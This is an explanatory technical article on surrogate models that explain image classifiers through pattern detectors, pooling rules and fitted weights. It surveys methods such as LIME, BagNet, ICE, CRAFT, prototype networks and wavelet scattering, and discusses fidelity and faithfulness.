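# Explaining Image Classifiers with Pattern-Detector Surrogates

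## What a pattern-detector surrogate is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "beagle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled photographs tunes the many adjustable numbers in these steps. For each label, the network computes a class score, or logit, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* as the amount of evidence for or against the class. For a yes-or-no task, the program accepts the class if its score passes a threshold. When there are many classes, it picks the one with the highest score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities without changing the ranking of the classes.

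It is hard to tell why a photograph scored 1 and not −2, because in a deep network the effect of one part of the picture usually depends on what the rest of the picture contains. One response is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that reproduces the network's outputs, and to study that instead. The network is then called the original classifier. A pattern-detector surrogate tests every position of the image for a set of small visual patterns, condenses each pattern's responses into one number, and adds those numbers using fixed weights.

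### What heat maps and local surrogates leave out

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions the score depends on. Occlusion is a simple way to make one. As Samek and colleagues describe it, the method covers a patch of the image, reruns the classifier and records how far the score falls. Repeating this for each patch fills in the map.

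A map of this kind gives only locations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps don't show what the network computes from those pixels, and looking at more images doesn't reveal it. As Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *AtomEx*, a heat map for "school bus" can highlight parts of an ambulance without showing which combination of features would have been enough for acceptance.

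*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a surrogate, but only around a single image. LIME first cuts the photograph into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the original classifier on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original photograph. The linear model has one on/off input per superpixel and a cap on how many superpixels may count (ten in the paper's image example). The result is a short list of regions, each with its coefficient from the linear model. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a Google image network, took around ten minutes.

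Those numbers apply to only one photograph. The next photograph has different superpixels and needs a new fit, so a superpixel that covers a wheel in one picture has no defined counterpart in another. LIME does better on text because words recur across documents, although their weights still change. Ribeiro and colleagues partly make up for this by showing users a representative selection of explained predictions, but these examples don't provide a general rule. They also concede that superpixels can't express some behaviour. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint over the whole picture, which a list of present and absent regions can't capture.

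A pattern-detector surrogate provides two things that both kinds of explanation lack: a vocabulary of patterns that stay the same from image to image, and a fixed rule for combining them.

### The general form

For one class and one image, the surrogate computes

class score = bias + Σ (weight × pooled response)

where the sum runs over all the detectors. A pattern detector is a function that gives a number at each image position, and the number expresses how strongly one local pattern is present there. Running a detector over the whole image produces a grid of such numbers, its response map. Each entry depends on a certain region of the image, the detector's receptive field at that position, which may be a few pixels wide or may take in the full picture. Pooling turns the response map into one number, for example its mean, its maximum or the area above a threshold.

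The weight is the same for every image. A pattern counts toward the class if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative. For each image, the detector adds its weight times its pooled response to the score, and this amount is called the detector's contribution. The bias is the score of an image in which every pooled response is zero. All the patterns together form the dictionary, and the surrogate can use only these patterns.

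In an invented example, a school-bus surrogate has a wheel detector and a window detector, and the image has four patches. The weights are 5 for wheels and 10 for windows, the bias is −3, and the surrogate accepts any image that scores above zero.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel response | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Window response | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
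| Patch score (5 × wheel + 10 × window − 3) | 7 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 |

With mean pooling, wheels contribute 5 × 0.2 = 1 and windows contribute 10 × 0.3 = 3. The class score is −3 + 1 + 3 = 1, so the surrogate accepts. Without the windows, the score is −3 + 1 = −2, so it rejects. Wheels at this strength are therefore evidence for a bus but not enough on their own, and a heat map cannot show the difference between evidence and sufficient evidence.

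The bottom row of the table reaches the same score by another route. It applies the weights and the bias to each patch separately, which gives 7, 3, −3 and −3, and then averages the four results. The answer is 1 again, and it would be for any numbers. Write rₖ(i) for the response of detector k at patch i, wₖ for its weight, b for the bias and N for the number of patches:

b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢ rₖ(i) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ b + Σₖ wₖ rₖ(i) ]

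Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order doesn't matter, and the bias can move inside the average because the average of N copies of b is b. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, writes out this identity for ordinary classifiers that end in average pooling and a single linear layer, a very common design. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had already used the same reordering to draw class activation maps, which are heat maps whose values add up to the class score, excluding the bias.

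Each patch therefore has an exact share of the score. Patch 1 contributes (4 + 6)/4 = 2.5 points, patch 2 contributes 6/4 = 1.5, the other two contribute nothing, and the bias subtracts 3. Computing these shares doesn't require covering parts of the image or sampling altered copies. Pooling by maximum or by area above a threshold is not linear, so the exchange generally fails for those methods.

An exact share belongs to a position in the response map, but the evidence behind it may have come from elsewhere in the picture. Karjauv warns that neighbouring receptive fields overlap, and that transformers (networks whose positions exchange information through an operation called attention) mix context across the whole image. Karjauv's tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show the size of the effect. In two attention-based networks, Swin and MaxViT, at least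 one background position gave the correct class the top score in about 90% of images. After Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to between 36% and 38%, so much of the apparent background evidence had come from the object.

Mean pooling also discards the arrangement of the patches. Shuffling the four patches of the toy bus leaves the score at 1. Brendel and Bethge (2019) point out in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* that, for a linear model of this type, five unconnected wheels and nothing else carry more evidence for "bike" than a regular photograph of a bicycle.

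### From textons to bags of features

The idea of summarizing a picture by how much of each small pattern it contains predates deep learning and comes from the study of human vision. Julesz (1981), in *Textons, the elements of texture perception, and their interactions*, argued that people tell textures apart at a glance by a few conspicuous local features, called textons, such as corners, blobs and the ends of lines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *From BoW to CNN*, report that the strong form of the theory held that two textures with the same density of each texton are indistinguishable at a glance. This is close to claiming that early human vision uses mean pooling.

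Julesz worked with artificial patterns and never defined textons rigorously, and the theory fell out of favour. Thomas Leung and Jitendra Malik revived it in 2001 with a definition a computer could apply. They ran a bank of filters over the images, clustered the responses, and treated each cluster centre as a texton. They could then represent an image as a histogram over a dictionary of textons.

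Object recognition researchers soon adopted the method and borrowed terms from text search. In 2003 Sivic and Zisserman, in *Video Google*, wanted to find every appearance of an object in a feature film. They described each small image region by 128 numbers, clustered the descriptions into roughly 16,000 "visual words", and indexed film frames by the words they contained, much as a search engine indexes web pages. A year later Csurka, Dance and colleagues, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, used the same method for classification. They assigned each patch to its nearest cluster centre, counted the patches in each cluster, and gave the counts to a standard classifier. On 1,776 images in seven classes, using 1,000 visual words and a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word as an independent clue, they correctly classified 80% of the tree images but only 44% of the building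 images.

That naive Bayes classifier has the general form. It multiplies the prior probability of a class by the probability of each visual word within the class, once for each time the word occurs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the log prior is the bias, a word's log probability is its weight, and the word's count is the pooled response.

Csurka and colleagues acknowledged that their "words" need not have a repeatable meaning, such as eyes or car wheels, because they chose the vocabulary for accuracy. This matters for explanation because the same dictionary can be used for every image and still be unintelligible.

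Bag-of-features classifiers were among the most successful methods for large-scale recognition before deep learning. Brendel and Bethge report that the best of them reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. Deep convolutional networks overtook them in 2012. Bag-of-features classifiers still appeal to people mainly because they are easy to interpret.

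### One formula, three relations to the original classifier

What a model of this kind explains depends on where its numbers came from as well as on its formula. In the literature, these numbers come from three different sources, which readers easily confuse.

A fitted surrogate is a separate model. Its makers run the original classifier on many images, record the outputs, and adjust the new model until its outputs match. A good surrogate also reproduces the original's mistakes, so if the original labels an ambulance "school bus", the surrogate should too. The fitting does not require the new model to compute its outputs in the same way as the original.

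Other models, such as Brendel and Bethge's BagNet, have this form from the start and learn from the true labels rather than by imitating another model. Splitting such a model's score into contributions restates its own computation. Rudin prefers inherently interpretable models in high-stakes settings because "they provide their own explanations". The split cannot explain a different network that happens to give similar answers.

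A re-description keeps the original classifier in place and rewrites its last layers in more readable terms. Class activation maps belong here. Zhou and colleagues treat each unit in the last convolutional layer as a map of where some visual pattern is present, and they take the weights straight from the network. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, start from the worry that single units may not mean much to a person. They collect the feature vectors from all positions in a matrix V and factorise it as V = SP + U. The rows of P are a small number of directions, or "concepts", S records how strongly each concept is present at each position, and U is whatever the factorisation missed. If the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer with weights W and bias b, then

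class score = mean(S) · PW + mean(U) · W + b

The product PW holds one weight per concept, and these weights are the same for every image. The equation is exact when it includes the leftover term, and dropping that term makes it an approximation with measurable error. *FaCT* (2025) extends this decomposition to earlier layers of a network by splitting each logit into concept contributions and then splitting late concepts into contributions from earlier ones. In one example, an early "curve" concept contributes 2.9% of the response of a later "wheel" concept.

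A model can move from one of these roles to another. Zhang and colleagues observe that one could discard the original's final layers and use their approximate model as the classifier, losing 2–5% in accuracy with 30 or more concepts. The approximate model would then be the deployed model, so the two would agree perfectly.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original classifier's on a stated set of images. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as one minus the expected disagreement, which for yes-or-no answers is the share of cases on which the two models agree. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes comparing outputs in this way as a common test of surrogates, either over a whole dataset or near one input.

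A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be bad at the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict quantities. Several surrogates matched their network's outputs closely but predicted the data less accurately than linear models trained directly on that data.

Faithfulness is whether the surrogate relies on the same patterns as the original classifier. Using a separate word for this is not a settled convention. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that researchers use both words for how well an explanation captures a model's true behaviour, so a paper that reports a "faithful" surrogate may have measured only agreement.

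The toy bus shows that a surrogate can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose the original classifier computes the wheel-and-window formula, but the surrogate's dictionary has yellow panels in place of windows. Suppose also that the panel detector responds exactly as the window detector would in every test image, because buses have both. With weight 10 on panels, the surrogate reproduces every score, so its fidelity is perfect. But if someone paints over the windows and leaves the panels alone, the original classifier's score drops to −2 and it rejects the image, while the surrogate's score stays at 1 and it accepts the image.

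Correlated features cause the same problem in practice. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could mimic the model well but give a false account of it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In the reverse of Rudin's example, they built a bail classifier that uses race and gender and explained it without mentioning either. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation as when they saw the classifier itself.

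Fidelity would be enough if two models made the same predictions only when they used the same reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) states this assumption explicitly. It fails on any set of images where yellow panels and windows always occur together, because a model that relies on the panels can make the same predictions as one that relies on the windows. Such failures are less likely when the images are more varied. If a surrogate still agreed with the original classifier after someone had removed the windows, then the panels, then the wheels, it would be much less likely to be relying on the wrong pattern.

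## Choosing the detectors and how much each can see

In the toy example, the surrogate failed because its dictionary contained yellow panels instead of the windows that the original classifier used, and no choice of weights could have fixed that. Before fitting a surrogate, the builder therefore has to choose where the patterns come from and how large a region of the image each detector's response may depend on. The builder can train new detectors, take them from the original classifier's layers, or write them as formulas. The size of the region matters because, as Karjauv's tests showed, evidence that appears at one position can come from elsewhere in the image.

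### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet so that each response depends only on a small patch of the image. It is a variant of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network.

A 3×3 convolution computes the new value at each position from the old values at that position and its eight neighbours. Stacking these layers widens the receptive field, because the neighbours' values already depend on their own neighbours. Each time the network halves its resolution, the spacing between adjacent positions doubles, to 2, 4 and then 8 image pixels, so later convolutions widen the field faster. With five 3×3 convolutions and a halving at the second, third and fourth, the field grows from 3 pixels across to 5, 9, 17 and then 33. A 1×1 convolution only recombines the values at a single position, so it doesn't widen the field.

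Brendel and Bethge built BagNet by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, and made versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear layer turns them into a score for every class. The image's score for each class is the average over all patches, so BagNet fits the general form, with mean pooling and the 2,048 features as its dictionary. The features have no names, and Brendel and Bethge saw no gain in interpretability from converting them into explicit visual words. A person can see how much each patch adds to each class score, but not which of the 2,048 patterns the patch contains.

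BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The 17-pixel result is about the level of AlexNet, the deep network that overtook bag-of-features classifiers in 2012. Accuracy was lower still with 9-pixel patches, a result that Brendel and Bethge show only in a plot. Despite its small patches, BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with about 570, because it does less downsampling and so has more positions to compute.

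The strength of each patch's evidence mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score in the 33-pixel version with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original.

Looking at the highest-scoring patches exposes shortcuts, which are features that predict a label in the data without being part of what the label means. Fingers in front of a greenish background were often the evidence for "tench", a large fish, because people hold the fish up for photographs. Lettering was the main evidence for "book jacket", so T-shirts and websites with text also scored highly. BagNet labelled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", and the most predictive patches showed the apple-like edges of cut cucumber.

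### Do ordinary deep networks work the same way?

Brendel and Bethge concluded from BagNet's success that many networks trained on ImageNet follow "at least in part" a similar strategy. If so, a model like BagNet could explain those networks well. They tested this on VGG-16, an older network with a simple design, and on the deeper ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

BagNet's class scores correlated with VGG-16's at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. BagNet and the ordinary networks also tended to do poorly on the same classes.

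Next they scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps the statistics of local features but destroys the overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find the scrambled images much harder to recognise.

In the masking test, they used BagNet's heat maps to choose which parts of an image to cover, then measured the effect on a different network. They covered 100 patches of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image. The table gives the average probability that remained for the network's leading class, so a lower number means that the covered parts mattered more. DeepLIFT was the most effective of four rival methods, all of which had access to the tested network's internals.

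| Network under test | DeepLIFT map | BagNet map, 17 pixels | BagNet map, 33 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

The last test was for interactions between parts of an image. If a network adds up local evidence, covering several well-separated patches at once should lower the score by the sum of the drops from covering each patch alone. Brendel and Bethge divided images into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. VGG-16 came close to simple addition when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. The deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

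These results don't all support the conclusion equally, because BagNet was trained on the labels and never on another network's outputs. Two classifiers trained on the same labels will give similar scores to the extent that both are right, even if they use different patterns. The correlation of 0.88 leaves about 23% of the variance in VGG-16's scores unexplained, and it is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the correlation between two ordinary networks. Brendel and Bethge call it only a first hint.

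The masking test has a similar weakness. Covering a dog's head will worsen the performance of almost any dog classifier, whether it uses the outline of the head or the texture of the fur. The test shows that the networks depend on the same places, but they may be using different patterns there.

The scrambling and interaction tests are better evidence because they examine the ordinary networks directly. However, the scrambling algorithm builds its images from the statistics of a network's hidden features, which rather favors VGG-16, and it is known not to work for ResNet and DenseNet designs. Together, the two tests support fairly well the claim that VGG-16 mostly adds up local evidence, but they support it much less for the deeper networks. BagNet shows that small patches contain enough information to predict most ImageNet labels, but using it to explain a particular network would require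 fitting it to that network's outputs and then checking the patterns.

### Taking patterns from the original classifier

A surrogate can reuse the features that the original classifier already computes at every position. Near the end of a typical network, these features form a coarse grid, perhaps 7×7, with a list of several hundred numbers at each position. A pattern can be a direction in the space of such lists, like the concepts of Zhang and colleagues, but it is hard to choose directions that mean something to a person.

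Clustering, the method behind textons and visual words, is the oldest approach. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, Liu and Arık (2020) clustered the activations of four layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 15 clusters per layer. Their surrogate predicts an image's class from how often each class occurred among the training images in the same clusters. It agreed with the original network on 92.3% of test images, but on only 61% for the 20 broad classes of the harder CIFAR-100 set. Each cluster groups whole images, such as horses facing one way, so this surrogate has no detectors for parts of an image.

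ACE, an earlier method, finds parts by clustering segments cut out of images, but it assigns each segment to exactly one cluster and discards outliers. ICE, a matrix factorisation method from Zhang and colleagues, instead gives every position a graded amount of each concept. They compared three ways to compute the concepts: clustering; principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions that capture the most variation; and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows only positive amounts of positive features.

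PCA had the highest fidelity, followed closely by NMF, with clustering last, but people found PCA's concepts the hardest to recognize. In a test, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they chose correctly 74.4% of the time with NMF, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with PCA, where guessing would give 20%. PCA was significantly worse than NMF on all three networks tested, while NMF's advantage over clustering was statistically significant on only one. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the network's features are never negative, so a direction that includes negative amounts of a feature doesn't correspond to anything visible. Fidelity alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing between dictionaries.

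In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also use NMF but learn the concepts from crops. They gather the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, and cut out random crops. They enlarge each crop to full size, run it through the network, and factorise the resulting activations. The network receives only the crop, so nothing outside it can influence its features. For a new image, they keep the concepts fixed and solve for the non-negative amounts of them that best reconstruct the image's activations.

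A late layer can merge several patterns into one concept. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises them again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. People without a background in machine learning succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be due to chance.

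A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and CRAFT traced the decision mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in pictures of people shovelling. Fel and colleagues also measured how well explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers on new images, with a score of 1 for people who had no explanation. For telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best heat map 1.34. For classifying leaves, the scores were closer, at 1.15 and 1.13. For telling two species of fox apart, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people predicted worse with it than without it.

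Factorisation usually yields a few dozen concepts per class, while a sparse autoencoder can supply thousands for all classes together. This small network represents each list of features as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then reconstructs the list from them. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the total activity of the dictionary entries. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier produces 768 numbers at each position in a 7×7 grid, and the autoencoder represented them with a dictionary of 8,192 entries while preserving 99.8% of their variance.

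Some of the features had recognisable themes, such as the passenger windows of airliners or the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight that Sharma studied closely responded to only one thing. One responded mostly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but sometimes to the engine. Blurring a 3×3 block of positions around a feature's strongest response changed the predicted class in 22.0% of cases, against 4.5% for a block placed at random. The random block is a lenient comparison, since it can fall on empty sky. Setting the feature itself to zero at every position never changed the prediction, and it lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, compared with 4.5 for the blur. The evidence in that region was apparently spread over many dictionary entries. A surrogate built on such a dictionary could match the original closely and still give an explanation made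 up of hundreds of tiny contributions.

### Why a highlighted patch can mislead

Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. ICE puts the features from all positions into one matrix, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so the two patches of grass can differ only if their features carry information about something besides the grass. Features in deep layers can carry such information, because their receptive fields may include the whole image.

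The problem has received the most attention in prototype networks, which are themselves classifiers. The best known is ProtoPNet (2019), which Rudin co-authored. Each of its detectors compares the features at every position with a prototype, a stored list of features taken from a patch of a training image. If d is the squared distance between the two lists, the response is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, so the response is large when the lists nearly coincide. The network then explains its output by showing part of the new image next to part of a training image and presenting the two as similar.

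Prototypes can also have names. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a classifier whose prototypes correspond to phrases such as "solid yellow wing". At locations where people had marked a body or car part, at least one of the ten most similar prototypes named that part in 66% of cases for birds, 70% for a set of ImageNet animals and 84% for cars. Accepting a match from any of ten prototypes is lenient, although some of the misses were reasonable descriptions that didn't name the part, such as "solid orange feather".

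To show where a prototype responded, ProtoPNet enlarges the response map to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that this ignores the receptive field, which is the set of pixels that a position's features depend on. In most of the networks researchers had used for this purpose, every position's field was the whole image. The smallest average field, in VGG-19, was about 70% of the image. The box shows where the response was highest, but the pixels that produced it may be anywhere. Carmichael and colleagues instead calculate each position's field exactly, choose a network whose fields are small, and highlight the field itself.

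A receptive field shows which pixels can influence a response, but distant ones might have very little influence. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left the pixels inside the box untouched and searched for small changes outside it that would weaken the prototype's response as much as possible. If the box contained all the evidence, these changes would have no effect. In one of their examples the response fell by 75%, and in another the box moved to a different part of the bird. These are worst cases found by deliberate search, and ordinary background changes may have much less effect. Still, they show that the box can't be read as the region the response depends on.

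The same caution applies to ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders when their maps are computed from late layers. CRAFT learns its concepts from isolated crops, but it measures them in a new image using features computed from the full image.

### Proto-BagNet

Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, fixed the problem by combining the two designs. They put prototypes on top of a BagNet, so that both the stored patch and the matching patch are exactly 33 pixels wide. The ResNet-50 commonly used in prototype networks has a receptive field 427 pixels wide, which covers most of each eye scan they studied, since they resized the scans to 496 pixels across.

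Proto-BagNet detects drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. Drusen fit inside a 33-pixel patch, so the researchers could use medical knowledge to choose the field size. The model has five prototypes for healthy scans and five for diseased ones, and it scores each prototype by the average of its five highest responses. An added training term pushes the prototypes apart, because earlier versions had learned near-duplicates.

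| Model | Test accuracy | Share of diseased scans detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 94.0% |

Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 diseased scans and ResNet-50 missed 2, a considerable difference for a screening test. Djoumessi and colleagues call the two models' performance comparable, though they acknowledge that some of their choices trade accuracy for interpretability.

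An eye specialist who saw only the image patches for the five disease prototypes could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen". In 40 scans that an ophthalmologist had annotated, 84% of the regions that best matched the disease prototypes contained drusen. ProtoPNet's prototypes, by contrast, covered almost the entire retina.

Djoumessi and colleagues then masked everything except the best-matching regions, and the model's ability to separate healthy from diseased scans hardly changed (0.9916 against 0.9918 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They present this as proof that the explanation is faithful, but the design nearly guarantees it, because the model computes its score from those regions alone and no pixel outside a 33-pixel field can affect a response. ProtoPNet lacks that guarantee. The guarantee applies to Proto-BagNet's own decisions, however, and the model was trained on diagnoses,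 so its explanations don't show how the more accurate ResNet-50 detects drusen.

### Detectors written as formulas

All the detectors so far come from training, so someone has to inspect them to find out what they respond to. The alternative is to start from filters whose meaning is already known. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this for textures in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, returning to Julesz's idea that people distinguish textures by their statistics.

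Their filters are wavelets, small striped patterns that fade out at the edges, each with a set orientation and stripe spacing. The response is strong wherever the image contains similar stripes. The scattering transform takes the magnitude of each response, applies wavelets again to the resulting map, and repeats. For two rounds, with x as the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ as wavelets, φ as a smoothing filter and ⋆ as the operation of sliding a filter over a map, one output is

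| |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ

The first round measures how much of a given stripe pattern is present at each position. The second measures how that amount varies across the image, and the smoothing then averages the result over a wide area. Every number is defined before the network's training begins.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues wrote this transform as a convolutional network, added a linear classifier, and then trained the filters. A penalty on distance from the original wavelets could keep the filters close to them. The table shows test accuracy with the full training data on DTD, a varied collection of textures, and on EuroSAT, satellite images of land use.

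| Version | DTD | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wavelets | 35.4% | 87.1% |
| Adjusted, no penalty | 43.3% | 94.5% |
| Adjusted, strongest penalty | 40.8% | 92.0% |
| Same network, random start | 34.1% | 92.0% |

Starting from wavelets helped most when data were scarce. With 0.5% of the EuroSAT training images, the adjusted network reached about 65%, compared with 45% from a random start.

After training, the filters still resembled wavelets much more than the randomly started network's filters did. With the strongest penalty, their orientations, spacings and widths had barely changed. On DTD, they changed considerably more without the penalty. That version also scored best, so some of its accuracy came from departing from the known definitions. On EuroSAT, they changed little in any version. Training also lets the network mix channels that the original transform keeps separate, and a filter's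 resemblance to a wavelet does not measure that mixing.

This network, too, is a classifier trained on labels. Its detectors could serve in a surrogate for another model, but they would suit a texture classifier better than one that recognises buses, because even a description as precise as "diagonal stripes eight pixels apart" doesn't identify a wheel.

### What speaks for each choice

The choice of detectors often depends on how much of the original classifier is accessible. Factorisation and sparse autoencoders need its internal activations, which a company that sells only predictions won't provide. A surrogate with its own detectors can be fitted to the classifier's outputs alone.

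| Detectors | Access needed | Region behind a response | Prospects for fidelity | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained, small field (BagNet) | Outputs | Exactly known, 9 to 33 pixels | Good if the original mostly adds up local evidence | Patch scores are clear, but features have no names |
| Factorised or sparse features of the original | Internal activations | Often the whole image | High, with a measurable remainder | Varies with the method, and meanings are often mixed |
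| Prototypes on a small-field network | Outputs | Exactly known, 33 pixels in Proto-BagNet | As for BagNet, with a smaller dictionary | Each pattern is a real image patch |
| Wavelets | Outputs | Set by the formula | Best for textures | Exact definitions, but no object parts |

Locality and fidelity conflict when the original classifier relies on relations between distant parts of an image. If the surrogate uses borrowed features, its responses can depend on those relations even when they look local on the map. Small-field detectors whose responses are added with fixed weights cannot represent the relations, so the surrogate's scores will be wrong on images where they matter. These visible errors are more useful to someone investigating the original classifier than responses that only look local, because they identify images on which local patterns cannot fully account for the decision.

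## Pooling the responses and fitting the weights

After choosing the detectors, the builder picks a pooling rule and fits the weights. The pooling rule builds in an assumption about the class, for example that one clear wheel is enough, or that the amount of wheel matters. Changing the weights won't correct a wrong assumption.

### Four ways to pool a response map

Vision transformers commonly use a 14×14 grid, which has 196 positions. On such a grid, detector A might respond with 1 at two positions and 0 at the other 194, while detector B responds with 0.05 everywhere.

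| Pooling rule | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.05 |
| Logical "or" (is any response above 0.5?) | 1 | 0 |
| Area above 0.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Area above 0.03 | 1% | 100% |

The mean ranks B about five times as high as A, and the maximum ranks A twenty times as high as B.

With mean pooling, a pattern's contribution to the class score depends on how much of the image it covers. This suits textures and satellite images of farmland, where the pattern fills the picture. With objects, however, the contribution changes with distance. If the same bus is twice as far away, its wheels cover a quarter of the area and contribute about a quarter as much.

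With maximum pooling, one clear instance of a pattern is enough to produce a high score, which suits small signs such as a single fatty deposit in an eye scan. The score doesn't reflect how often the pattern occurs, because the maximum is 1 whether the detector responds 1 at one position or at all 196. Maximum pooling is also sensitive to false alarms. If a detector wrongly responds 1 at 1% of positions, independently of one another, the maximum will be 1 in 86% of images that don't contain the pattern, while the mean will stay around 0.01. In practice, errors at neighbouring positions tend to occur together, so the figure would be lower, but one false alarm can still determine the maximum for the whole image.

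The logical "or" is the maximum for detectors that output only yes or no. It relies on the same assumption about the class as the maximum, and it also discards how strong the match was.

The area above a threshold is a compromise. A threshold of 0.5 removes B's faint responses but still counts repeated strong ones. But the result depends heavily on the threshold, and lowering it to 0.03 puts B far ahead of A. The scorecards of Tredowicz and colleagues add a second threshold, on the area itself, so a pattern counts in full once it covers enough of the image.

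### When the average hides the right answer

Choosing a pooling rule is a familiar problem in multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each label belongs to a bag of items and the individual items are unlabeled. Here the photograph is the bag and the grid positions are the items. The label "garden spider" applies to the whole photograph, although most positions may show web or leaves.

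Karjauv applies this view to ordinary classifiers that end in average pooling and a linear layer. The class score is the mean of the scores at all positions, so one can apply the last layer at each position before pooling and see which class scores highest there. Karjauv did this with five networks trained on ImageNet. The networks classified 78–85% of images correctly, but the right class scored highest in at least one position on the labelled object in about 94–95% of images. So for each network, the right class scored highest somewhere on the object in at least 65% of the images it misclassified.

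The contrast is sharper on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that defeat standard classifiers. There Karjauv counted any position in the image.

| Network | Right for the whole image | Right class among its top five | Right class wins at some position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 3.8% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2% | 24.8% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9% | 43.9% | 51.9% |
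| Swin | 18.0% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
| MaxViT | 23.3% | 49.2% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the correct images shows that the right class won somewhere in at least 28% of EfficientNet's errors and at least 44% of MaxViT's.

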